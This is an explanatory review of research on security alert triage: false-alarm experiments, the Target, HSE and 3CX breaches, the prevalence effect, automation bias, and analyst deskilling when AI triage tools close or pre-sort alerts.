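Lucas Layman and William Roden tested how false alarms affect security triage in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses. Participants played junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each of 50 impossible-travel alerts to a senior colleague. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, while the other saw seven true and 43 false (86% false). Participants did not know the share of false alarms and got no feedback during the main task. The researchers discarded the data of one person who failed an attention check, leaving groups of 25 and 26.

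The companion paper, *Cry Wolf*, describes the alerts, which Roden and Layman modelled on real ones from the university. Each alert showed the cities of two logins, the time between them, the successful and failed attempts, the type of internet provider and the estimated chance of a VPN. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on reading the other fields. One true alarm showed logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary telecom providers. A false alarm showed a phone in Miami and a computer in London within an hour; it was false because a phone abroad can connect through its home country first.

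| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Recall, median | 83% | 86% |
| Recall, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |

The paper reports these results as 47% lower precision (a difference of 47 percentage points) and 40% slower work, both statistically significant. Layman and Roden found no significant difference in recall, which they call "sensitivity", though it is not the sensitivity of signal detection theory.

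Precision would have fallen even if the analysts' judgement had been the same, because fewer of the 86% group's alarms were true. The averages imply that the 50% group wrongly escalated about 28% of its harmless alerts. Had the 86% group behaved the same way, its precision would have been about 31%, close to the median it achieved. It wrongly escalated a slightly smaller share, about 23%. Converting the averages into d′ gives roughly 1.4 for the 50% group and 1.2 for the 86% group. The 86% group's criterion was also slightly stricter, which is the direction the theory recommends when attacks are rarer.

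Participants in the 86% group also worked more slowly, which is better evidence of a change in behaviour. They spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alert, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. False alarms may take longer to judge, but that would explain the whole gap only if they took about 24 seconds each and true alarms about eight. Layman and Roden did not compare the times for false and true alarms. They suggest that people who saw few true alarms had less chance to learn what one looks like, or that an unreliable system made people verify more.

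The experiment therefore supports the part of the alert fatigue account that says a higher share of false alarms can slow triage and so lengthen the queue. Participants showed no sign of giving up on the alarms. One person in the 86% group instead reported having "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Ratings of effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups, and average confidence was identical.

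The study could hardly have detected long-term fatigue, because the session lasted about an hour and participants had no competing work. The recall result is also weak evidence of no harm. Participants in the 86% group had only seven true alarms, so each miss lowered a participant's recall by 14 percentage points and the scores were noisy. The group's mean recall was also nine points lower. Layman and Roden suggest that a clear drop may appear only when true alarms are much rarer.

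### Why interview studies disagree

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper's introduction states that no participant considered false positives a major issue, but its table shows that one analyst and two managers did. Participants complained much more often about not being able to see all the devices and networks they had to defend.

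Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explore this finding because their own survey suggested the opposite. Of the 20 practitioners surveyed, 14 reported frequent false positives and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Both studies were small and neither observed analysts at work, but their results conflict less than they first appear to.

False positives can be frequent without being a major problem. All of Kokulu and colleagues' participants manually tuned their systems to reduce them, and one manager described a "pretty good cycle for tuning". A team that does this well may feel little pressure from false alarms, but tuning can also make it miss real attacks. Another manager said he could eliminate every false positive, but "I am going to miss some of the true positives".

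The two groups may also have used "false positive" differently. A practitioner who applies the term only to a tool's mistakes, and not to benign triggers, will report far fewer false positives even with the same number of harmless alerts in the queue.

Working conditions differed too. Thirteen of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 participants worked in their organisation's own SOC, while ten of Alahmadi and colleagues' 21 interviewees worked for outside providers. An in-house manager described analysts who could ask a colleague three feet away. An engineer at a provider said that security classifications could keep an analyst from seeing a customer's network diagrams. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because an analyst at one of the in-house SOCs also called dealing with false positives the tedious part of the job.

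Poor visibility may be the closest thing to common ground between the two studies. Kokulu and colleagues list it among the usual causes of high false-positive rates, and Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly mentioned the information they lacked about the networks they watched. An analyst who doesn't know what a server is for can't quickly dismiss a harmless alert about it. Interviewees might describe this same difficulty as either a false-positive problem or a missing inventory.

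## Have dismissed alerts led to real breaches?

Yes, security tools raised relevant alerts at least a week before anyone recognised the attacks on the retailer Target in 2013, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) in 2021 and the phone-software company 3CX in 2023. But only the 3CX case offers direct evidence that earlier false alarms led people to discount a true one. At the HSE, hardly anyone was watching the alerts or knew what they meant. The role of alert fatigue at Target is mostly conjecture.

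### Target, 2013

In November 2013, attackers entered Target's network with a password they had reportedly stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put software on the shops' tills that copied card details as customers paid, then installed a second program on an internal server to send the data out. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled an official account, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

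FireEye, a malware detection product, raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the second program on 30 November, and more when they updated it around midnight on 2 December. Symantec's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. Target's security team did not react and had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. Card data began to leave the network on 2 December. According to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, a response to the early alerts could therefore have prevented the theft.

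Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them. That was 12 days after the first FireEye alert. The attackers took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggested that Target's team could have mistaken the alert, generically named "malware.binary", for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". They did not establish whether it was, and their report doesn't include how many alerts FireEye produced, how many were false, or who read the ones about the breach. Their account is consistent with an overloaded analyst, a sceptical analyst, or an alert that nobody opened.

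False alarms may have contributed to the Target breach in another way. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, cites two experts who said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned off automatic deletion. The product was known for flagging harmless data, and deleting that data could halt a company's email and web traffic. If Target turned the feature off for the same reason, false positives led it to remove a safeguard that did not depend on an analyst's attention.

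According to the same post, intruders at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they believed them to be false positives. This would be a clearer example than Target of staff disbelieving alerts, but the post mentions it only in passing.

### Ireland's Health Service Executive, 2021

The evidence on the HSE, Ireland's public health service, is much better. Its board commissioned PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), for which the consultants spoke to more than 190 people and analysed over 2,500 documents and other records. The HSE has 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices.

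On 18 March 2021, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the activity without blocking it, and the HSE did not investigate. The attackers did little more until 7 May, when they broke into the HSE's servers and the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six of them. The HSE did not pick up these alerts until its outside security provider emailed about them on 12 May.

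Staff then responded with routine IT fixes. They ran the scans the provider had requested. The provider wrote again on 13 May to say that the software had not dealt with threats on at least 16 systems, and the security operations team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

Meanwhile, a hospital had warned the HSE of suspicious activity that seemed to come from the HSE's own network. PwC calls it Hospital A, and the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies it as Beaumont Hospital. The HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that it was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around". Nobody connected the hospital's warning with the antivirus alerts.

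At about 01:00 on 14 May, 44 days after the first detection, the attackers launched ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The HSE shut down all its IT systems, and its managers estimated that the attack had encrypted 80% of them. More than half of Ireland's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Decrypting all the servers took until mid-August, even though the attackers released the key within a week.

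PwC said the response was weak because the HSE lacked expertise and a process for handling such incidents. The HSE had no SOC and only about 15 cybersecurity staff, two of them students. Nobody monitored the antivirus software around the clock, and too many false alarms can't explain why staff missed alerts they weren't reading.

One hospital did consider its alerts but decided not to investigate. On 10 May, Hospital C asked its own security provider whether the Cobalt Strike alerts were a concern. The provider replied that the antivirus software had handled the threat, so "the risk is low here". But the software had detected malicious files on two systems and failed to quarantine them, and on 14 May the attackers launched ransomware at the hospital too. The provider trusted the tool too much, which is closer to the automation paradox than to alert fatigue.

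### 3CX, 2023

More than 600,000 organisations use 3CX's app for internet phone calls. The company's own account, *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, traces a break-in at the company to 2022, when an employee installed a tampered trading program on a personal computer. The attackers stole the employee's work login and eventually reached the servers where 3CX builds its software. In March 2023, customers began to download versions of the app that contained the attackers' code. This is called a supply-chain attack because the attackers reach their victims through a supplier.

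On 22 March, a customer asked on 3CX's forum about alerts from the security product SentinelOne that flagged the 3CX app. The support team knew of the detections but took no action for a week, according to Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*. When another customer suggested that 3CX ask SentinelOne whether this was a false positive, a 3CX representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call them all and left the enquiry to the customer, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. A statement quoted in BornCity's *Additional information about the compromised 3CX desktop app*, apparently from 3CX, says the company did contact SentinelOne but never received the information it wanted.

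Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, also knew about the alerts. He told CyberScoop, in *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, that antivirus tools flag internet phone apps "quite frequently" and that "we didn't take it that seriously". In a Register story that appears in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said that the company had not ignored the alert. He said it had checked the app on VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and had found nothing, either then or when it checked again a few days later. On 29 March, a week after the forum post, CrowdStrike and other security firms announced that the app was compromised.

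Galea's account is good evidence of the cry-wolf effect, because he made the decision himself and said that frequent flags had led him to discount a real one. It is less useful as evidence about SOC analysts, because he was judging an alert about his own company's product. He also gave no figure for how many earlier alerts had been false, and he was explaining an embarrassing mistake to a reporter the day after it became public.

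The way 3CX checked its alerts was also part of the problem. Participants in Manzey and colleagues' study could check a doubtful alarm against reliable data, but 3CX used VirusTotal, which twice returned a wrong result. A clean scan is weak evidence against new malware, because antivirus engines may not recognise it yet.

Other signs were reassuring too. Apple had checked the Mac version and found no malware. The malicious code waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, and Huntress' *3CX VoIP software compromise supply chain threats* suggests this may be why some users had seen nothing suspicious.

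Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes how the company's AI blocked the 3CX app before the attack was publicly known. Customers complained angrily that their call centres couldn't work, and Palo Alto's researchers needed almost a day to find out what the AI had detected. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it illustrates how hard it can be, even for specialists, to tell a correct alert from a false positive.

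It is unclear how much damage the week's delay caused. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of people had probably downloaded the infected update, but the attackers seem to have sent further malware to only a small subset of customers, including cryptocurrency firms. According to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, there was no evidence that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency before they were exposed.

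### How much of this was alert fatigue?

News coverage tends to describe all such cases as ignored warnings, but the causes differed.

| Possible cause | Target | HSE | 3CX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief after false alarms | Conjecture | No evidence | Yes, by the chief executive's own account |
| Tool that detected without blocking | Yes | Yes | Varied between customers |
| Too few or inexperienced staff | No evidence | Yes | No evidence |
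| Unclear responsibility | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Failed escalation | Unclear | Yes | Accounts conflict |

The 3CX alert reached the company's chief executive, but it was unclear which company was responsible for following it up. 3CX expected its customers to ask SentinelOne about the alert, while at least one customer expected 3CX to do it. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where its staff promise to pass customers' alerts on to the relevant security company.

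A filter that removed false alarms might have made 3CX take the SentinelOne alert more seriously. It would have done little for the HSE, which needed people to read the alerts and the authority to act on them. At both Target and the HSE, the tool was set only to detect, so stopping the attack depended on someone reading an alert and responding in time. None of the three cases involved an AI system closing an alert, so they offer no direct evidence on how often triage agents dismiss real ones.

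### What breaches can't tell us about ignored alerts

People usually investigate and report on ignored alerts only when a breach follows, so famous cases are weak evidence of how dangerous it is to dismiss a typical alert.

Suppose 1,000 companies each dismiss 10,000 alerts a year unread, and 20 of these 10 million alerts are early signs of serious breaches at 20 different companies. Anyone who studies those 20 breaches will find an ignored alert in each one, yet only one in 500,000 dismissed alerts leads to a breach. Dismissing alerts unread is still risky, because 2% of the companies suffer a serious breach each year after ignoring a warning.

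After a breach, an investigator can often find a relevant alert even if the analysts were careful. Seven of the 11 successful attacks in Yang and colleagues' data triggered at least one relevant alert, among millions of others. The more alerts a company's tools produce, the more likely one will look like a missed warning afterwards.

The 3CX forum thread *False positive EDR System Alert* describes a kind of dismissal that rarely gets studied. A customer reported that the security product ESET had flagged the 3CX app. Staff asked for details, received no update and marked the case as a false positive, partly because nobody else had reported anything similar. They may well have been right, but the absence of other reports is weak evidence, and if they were wrong, people might never find out. Estimating how often such decisions are mistaken would require investigating a random sample of dismissed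 alerts, including those with no known consequences.

Hindsight also distorts judgements about individual alerts. An investigator who knows that "malware.binary" was the start of a huge theft reads that alert by itself, but Target's staff would have seen it alongside whatever else was in the queue that day. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many alerts they had, how often that type had been false and how long each took to check.

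The HSE case is less open to this objection because other organisations faced the same attackers in the same week and didn't know the outcome either. Beaumont Hospital called in incident responders on 12 May and reset 4,500 passwords. The Department of Health received a warning from its security provider on 13 May and installed software that blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. PwC concluded that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded similarly. The HSE already had a contract for emergency help with critical incidents but did not use it when the alerts came in.

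## Why do a tool's remaining errors get harder to catch as it improves?

As a detection or triage tool improves, a reviewer has to check more correct decisions to find each wrong one. The remaining errors also tend to be attacks that look harmless, and people may miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. Over time, reviewers may lose the skill that checking requires, or never acquire it. The first effect follows from arithmetic, but the evidence for the others is mixed, and most measurements of lost skill come from medicine.

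### Bainbridge's argument applied to triage

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She drew on other researchers' studies and ran no experiments herself, so each step of her argument may or may not hold in a SOC.

Designers automate the work they can specify and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In a SOC, a filter can easily close an impossible-travel alert when the second address is on the list of company VPNs. An alert about an administrator logging in from a new country during a week's leave is more likely to reach a person.

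This step of Bainbridge's argument applies mainly to tools that close alerts by themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it judging alerts. The researchers therefore built an assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts a report but leaves the verdict to the analyst, so analysts who use it still see the easy cases.

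Automation leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over a plant at short notice is hard because the operator has had no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room up to half an hour early for this purpose. Security analysts are usually better off because the logs will still be there in an hour, but an intruder may act in the meantime.

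Monitoring automation is harder in a SOC than in a plant. A fault in a plant usually shows up eventually in a temperature or pressure, although Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. A wrongly closed alert may never be noticed, because it is one closed ticket among thousands and nothing prompts the analyst to take over.

Finally, automation gives operators less practice. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, and recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators who were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

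The university SOC was in a similar position. Its managers let only the more experienced analysts use the assistant, to reduce the chance that anyone would overlook its mistakes. These analysts had all worked there for at least six months. The precaution was sensible, but a SOC can take it only while it still has analysts who learned triage without the assistant.

### Attention during a long watch

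The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals during a long watch. Citing Mackworth's 1950 research, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an alarm system has to do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system is not working. SOCs now have detection tools to watch the logs while analysts wait for alerts, but they still have the problem of noticing when those tools aren't working.

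In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested whether people monitoring a simulated network detect less over time. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers from an American air force base and the local population watched a scrolling display of internet addresses and port numbers and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already on the screen. The volunteers detected about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

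The researchers also varied how often the display changed and how often a change contained a match. The table shows the share of matches that participants detected.

| | Matches in 5% of updates | Matches in 20% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 56% | 77% |

Rarity made no difference at the slow pace but seemed to matter a great deal at the fast one, though the difference between the two paces narrowly missed statistical significance. Each condition had only six people, and those watching for rare matches at the slow pace had about four to find every ten minutes.

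Sawyer and colleagues suggested 30-minute shifts for people who do this kind of work. Their experiment provides limited support for that suggestion because participants compared digits, a task the researchers acknowledge a computer could do.

The vigilance decrement is less clear in a more realistic test. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, built a task that spans three monitors and requires some security skills. With the task held at its hardest settings, performance improved over time, perhaps because participants were still learning. Performance declined when the difficulty rose from the lowest settings to the highest during the session, but the added difficulty could explain that decline without any loss of attention.

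An analyst doing triage has to decide on every alert in the queue, so they cannot miss one just by looking away, as someone keeping watch can. The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch, is more likely to affect someone scrolling through a long list of alerts that a tool has already closed.

### Do people miss more attacks when attacks are rare?

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the prevalence effect with a simulated clerical job. Each participant handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (three, 15 or 60 emails) were attacks. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), participants received brief training on phishing and knew the study was about detecting it, but did not know how many attacks to expect.

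Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Across the three rates, accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, falling by about the same amount each time the attack rate halved. Going from 2% to 1% therefore lowers accuracy about as much as going from 20% to 10%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because automation that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest.

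The participants were students, not analysts. The 2021 survey reports 30 participants, while *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, reports 33. If the three groups were equal, only about ten people worked at the 1% rate, and they saw about 30 attacks between them. Three rates are also too few to establish the shape of a curve.

In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to repeat the experiment with real emails, and more of them, but did not find the effect. The groups, which saw phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, did not differ significantly in the share of phishing emails they missed, in their sensitivity or in their criterion. This does not rule out an effect, since people who see very few attacks give a researcher few chances to measure misses. Kaspersky notes that psychologists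 generally regard the prevalence effect as proven, so it would be surprising if security tasks were exempt. But its size in security is uncertain, and none of these experiments tested working analysts.

### Blocking attacks and filtering alerts have opposite effects

How automation affects an analyst's ability to catch attacks depends on what the automation removes from the queue. The 2021 survey concludes more generally from Sawyer and Hancock's work on the prevalence paradox that users' ability to detect malicious actions falls as automation in attack detection rises.

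Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten concern real attacks. If a better firewall stops eight of those attacks before they set off any alert, the share of alerts that are real falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. An office worker behind a good email filter is in the same situation, which Sawyer and Hancock simulated. Now suppose an AI tool instead sorts the original alerts into two piles.

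| | Alerts | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| "Suspicious" pile | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| "Harmless" pile | 9,500 | 1 | about 0.01% |
| Better firewall, no sorting | 9,992 | 2 | 0.02% |

An analyst who works through the suspicious pile meets attacks 18 times as often as in the original queue, so the prevalence effect should make her better at spotting them. In the harmless pile, attacks are a tenth as common as in the original queue, so human review is weakest there, and that pile contains all the attacks the tool wrongly dismissed.

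In the earlier signal-detection example, which weighted attacks 20 times as heavily as harmless alerts, an analyst who followed the best policy would escalate about 69% of the attacks in the suspicious pile but only about 2% of those in the harmless pile. She would be just as skilled and attentive in both, but she should require much stronger evidence before escalating an alert from the harmless pile.

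She could catch more attacks by accepting more needless escalations. If attacks counted 1,000 times as heavily as harmless alerts, the best policy would catch about 45% of the attacks in the harmless pile but would also produce about 160 needless escalations a day. That might be worthwhile for an organisation that fears a single breach more than anything else.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that attacks the tool has marked harmless are as easy to recognise as any others. The tool marked them harmless after examining much of the same evidence that the analyst will see. If a tool improves by learning to recognise the obvious attacks, the ones it still misses will be the ones that look most like ordinary activity, and they would be hard to spot even if they were common.

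As the tool improves, each missed attack also takes longer to find. At ten minutes an alert, checking everything the tool dismissed as harmless would take nearly 1,600 hours, or a full day's work for about 200 analysts, to find one attack. If the tool became ten times better and dismissed one attack every ten days, finding it would take ten times as long. The organisation would be safer because fewer attacks would get through, but a human reviewer would contribute less and less to that safety.

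An attacker can make real attacks a smaller share of the analyst's queue. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which somebody floods a network with activity that detection tools flag but people can easily dismiss. The real attack then arrives among thousands of decoys. A filter that recognised the decoys would remove much of this clutter from the queue, but if it dismissed the real attack too, that attack would be hidden among the alerts marked harmless.

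### Is complacency a fault?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less, a tendency researchers call complacency. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively if the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Plants often made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A required "reviewed by" box on each closed alert could fail in the same way.

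Reviewers have limited attention, so checking a tool's output less is often the right decision. In the two piles above, an analyst finds one attack for about every nine hours spent on the suspicious pile, compared with nearly 1,600 hours on the harmless one. She would be using her time well if she finished the suspicious pile before starting the harmless one, even if that choice led to a breach. Calling her complacent implies that she was at fault, which a missed attack alone does not show. One would also have to know how often she should have checked, given the tool's error rate and the harm a missed attack could do.

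Some evidence suggests that people adjust their checking sensibly. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, participants checked containers that set off no alarm far more often when the system missed slightly more faults. But those participants had seen accurate error figures. Analysts rarely have such figures for wrongly closed alerts, so they must judge the tool by the mistakes they happen to learn about. An analyst can therefore reduce her checking in line with everything she has seen and still check far too little.

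Checking closed alerts also reveals how often the tool is wrong, a benefit that the hours-per-attack comparison leaves out. Suppose the company reorganises its network and the filter starts dismissing five attacks a day instead of one. An analyst who has stopped looking at the alerts marked harmless will carry on as before. It makes sense for her to skip any particular closed alert, but if everybody skips all of them, nobody will notice that the tool has become worse. This is the strongest reason to treat complacency as a problem, though one that has more to do with how the organisation assigns the work than with anybody's character.

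People sometimes override a machine rather than relax and let it run. Bainbridge mentioned an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She also quoted a 1972 paper by Sinaiko, which reported that people let a computer do most of the work when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If analysts behaved like that, they would be least likely to override a triage tool on quiet days, when they had the most time to check it.

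### Triage as a training ground

If analysts need skill to catch a tool's errors, it matters where they acquire it. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, students worked 10 to 20 hours a week for one or two years, mostly on Tier 1 triage. The SOC treated this as both education and a way to get the work done.

Part of what the analysts learned was specific to the place where they worked. Experienced analysts ran 108 alerts through the assistant. It marked 40 as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which detects Cloudflare tunnels, a way to make a computer reachable from the internet through Cloudflare's network. Each connection looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students often set them up. Banstola and colleagues describe this as a base rate that "lives in the analyst's head", because no system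 the assistant could query contained it.

Nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right about those alerts, and the same assumption might have helped an intruder who used such a tunnel. But the example shows the kind of knowledge a person can use to correct a tool, and a new analyst would probably gain it by closing many such alerts. If an AI system closed them all, the next group of students would have fewer chances to learn what is normal on their network. A SOC can write some of this knowledge down, but only after someone has learned it. For example, the analysts could edit the assistant's standing instructions, and several used versions that included their own investigation routines.

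*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It predicts that if AI does all the basic vulnerability scans, ticket triage and log analysis, the industry will eliminate the work that trains its future senior experts. Operators would then be able to run powerful agents but lack the knowledge to correct them when they failed. The paper presents no data on analysts' skills.

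Security managers share the concern to some extent. Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026) lists "eroding analyst skills" among the real risks of AI, along with over-reliance and decisions that nobody can explain. It presents a survey of 500 security professionals that the research firm Omdia conducted for Rapid7, a security vendor, in February and March 2026. About four in five respondents were security chiefs or managers of security operations, and only 3% were threat hunters or incident responders, so the survey is mainly evidence of what managers worry about. Measuring skill loss would require testing how well analysts triage without AI, before and after a period of using it.

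### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Researchers have run tests of that kind on doctors who use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 Polish endoscopists. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After AI had become routine, the rate in colonoscopies they performed without it was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

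This is the most striking measurement of skill loss from AI, but it compares two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the clinics' workload could account for some of the difference. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors detected at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

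| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Once they no longer had it, six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than before they used AI, five found them more often and two about equally often, which looks like ordinary variation. The trial could have missed a modest effect, especially among the inexperienced doctors, some of whom performed few procedures in the last phase.

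Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the different results. Budzyń and colleagues tested Polish doctors without AI during a period when they were using it on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any decline may therefore be a temporary change of habit that disappears once the tool is gone. That would be only partly reassuring for a SOC, because an analyst who uses an AI tool every day and occasionally works without it is in the same position as the Polish doctors. The errors she has to catch also occur while the tool is in use.

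Triage also depends more on knowledge and reasoning than spotting a polyp does. This could make triage skills more or less durable, and the colonoscopy studies don't show which. The aviation research that Bainbridge cites involves work more like triage in this respect, but it does not measure lasting skill. In a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed pilots to think about other things. A SOC tool that gathers evidence might similarly leave an analyst more time to think about a difficult incident.

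### Could an assistant teach analysts instead?

An AI assistant could also train junior analysts by answering their questions as they come up. Analysts already use language models this way. Banstola and colleagues cite research by Singh and colleagues on 3,090 queries from 45 SOC analysts over ten months. The analysts used the models mainly to make sense of what they were seeing, interpret low-level records and improve their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. The research describes what analysts asked for but does not show that they could later work without the help.

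The assistant at the university displayed each reasoning step, each query and its raw response. A beginner could follow an investigation from start to finish and see why it went from an internet address to a particular laptop. But the study cannot show whether beginners would learn from this, because the managers had reserved the assistant for experienced people.

Bainbridge doubted that people learn much from a computer's advice. She argued that people who follow instructions get no practice in working out what to do, and research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. A display that makes everything obvious might therefore teach very little. The Norwegian results fit her doubt. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement with AI to persist after they removed it, but after adjusting for differences between patients,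 they found that the inexperienced doctors were no better than before using it.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. The equivalent in a SOC would be for analysts to triage some alerts without seeing the AI's work. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so she advised teaching general strategies instead of responses to particular failures. This training takes time that the automation was meant to save, and Bainbridge thought that operators of the most successful automation might need the most training, because they would get so little practice in their normal work.

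## Do analysts accept an AI's verdict when it is wrong?

Analysts often accept a wrong verdict of "harmless". Bono (2025) tested this at Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Professional analysts missed 46% of the phishing emails that an AI had wrongly marked as harmless, while analysts without the AI missed 17%. Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no clear difference. It is harder to say whether the analysts trusted the AI too much, because its harmless verdicts were right 95% of the time and Microsoft had told the analysts so.

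### The two errors of automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can erode people's control over an AI system. It leads to errors of commission, which means acting on a wrong alarm, such as suspending an employee's account because a tool labelled her VPN login an intrusion. It also leads to errors of omission, which means failing to act because the machine indicated that all was well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and monitoring found both errors with older, non-AI systems, and the bias seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

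In much of the older research, omissions occurred because a machine gave no warning. A triage agent labels an alert harmless and gives reasons. An analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict is following bad advice, but the result is the same as an omission because nobody responds to the attack.

Analysts also miss attacks without AI, so a missed attack doesn't prove automation bias. Measuring the bias requires a comparison group that judges the same alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts.

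Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday reviewed 48 articles on SOC automation for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024) and found that technical approaches dominate the field. They recommend that tools show their track record, their confidence in each recommendation and the reasoning behind it. Their companion review, *Humans and Automation* (2024), adds that SOCs can reduce bias and complacency by automating well-defined processes and responses to well-understood, less severe threats, while analysts keep the ambiguous work. Analysts can't defer to the tool's verdicts on automated work if they don't see them, but the tool can still make mistakes.

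One of the two reviews states that SOCs cannot tolerate false negatives, while the other lists it as a drawback that automated tools compete on low false-negative rates, because this floods analysts with alerts. Analysts may not want to share decisions with a machine. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts, who preferred fully human or fully automated handling to anything in between.

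### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono took 93 random reports from Microsoft's own staff. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted some errors.

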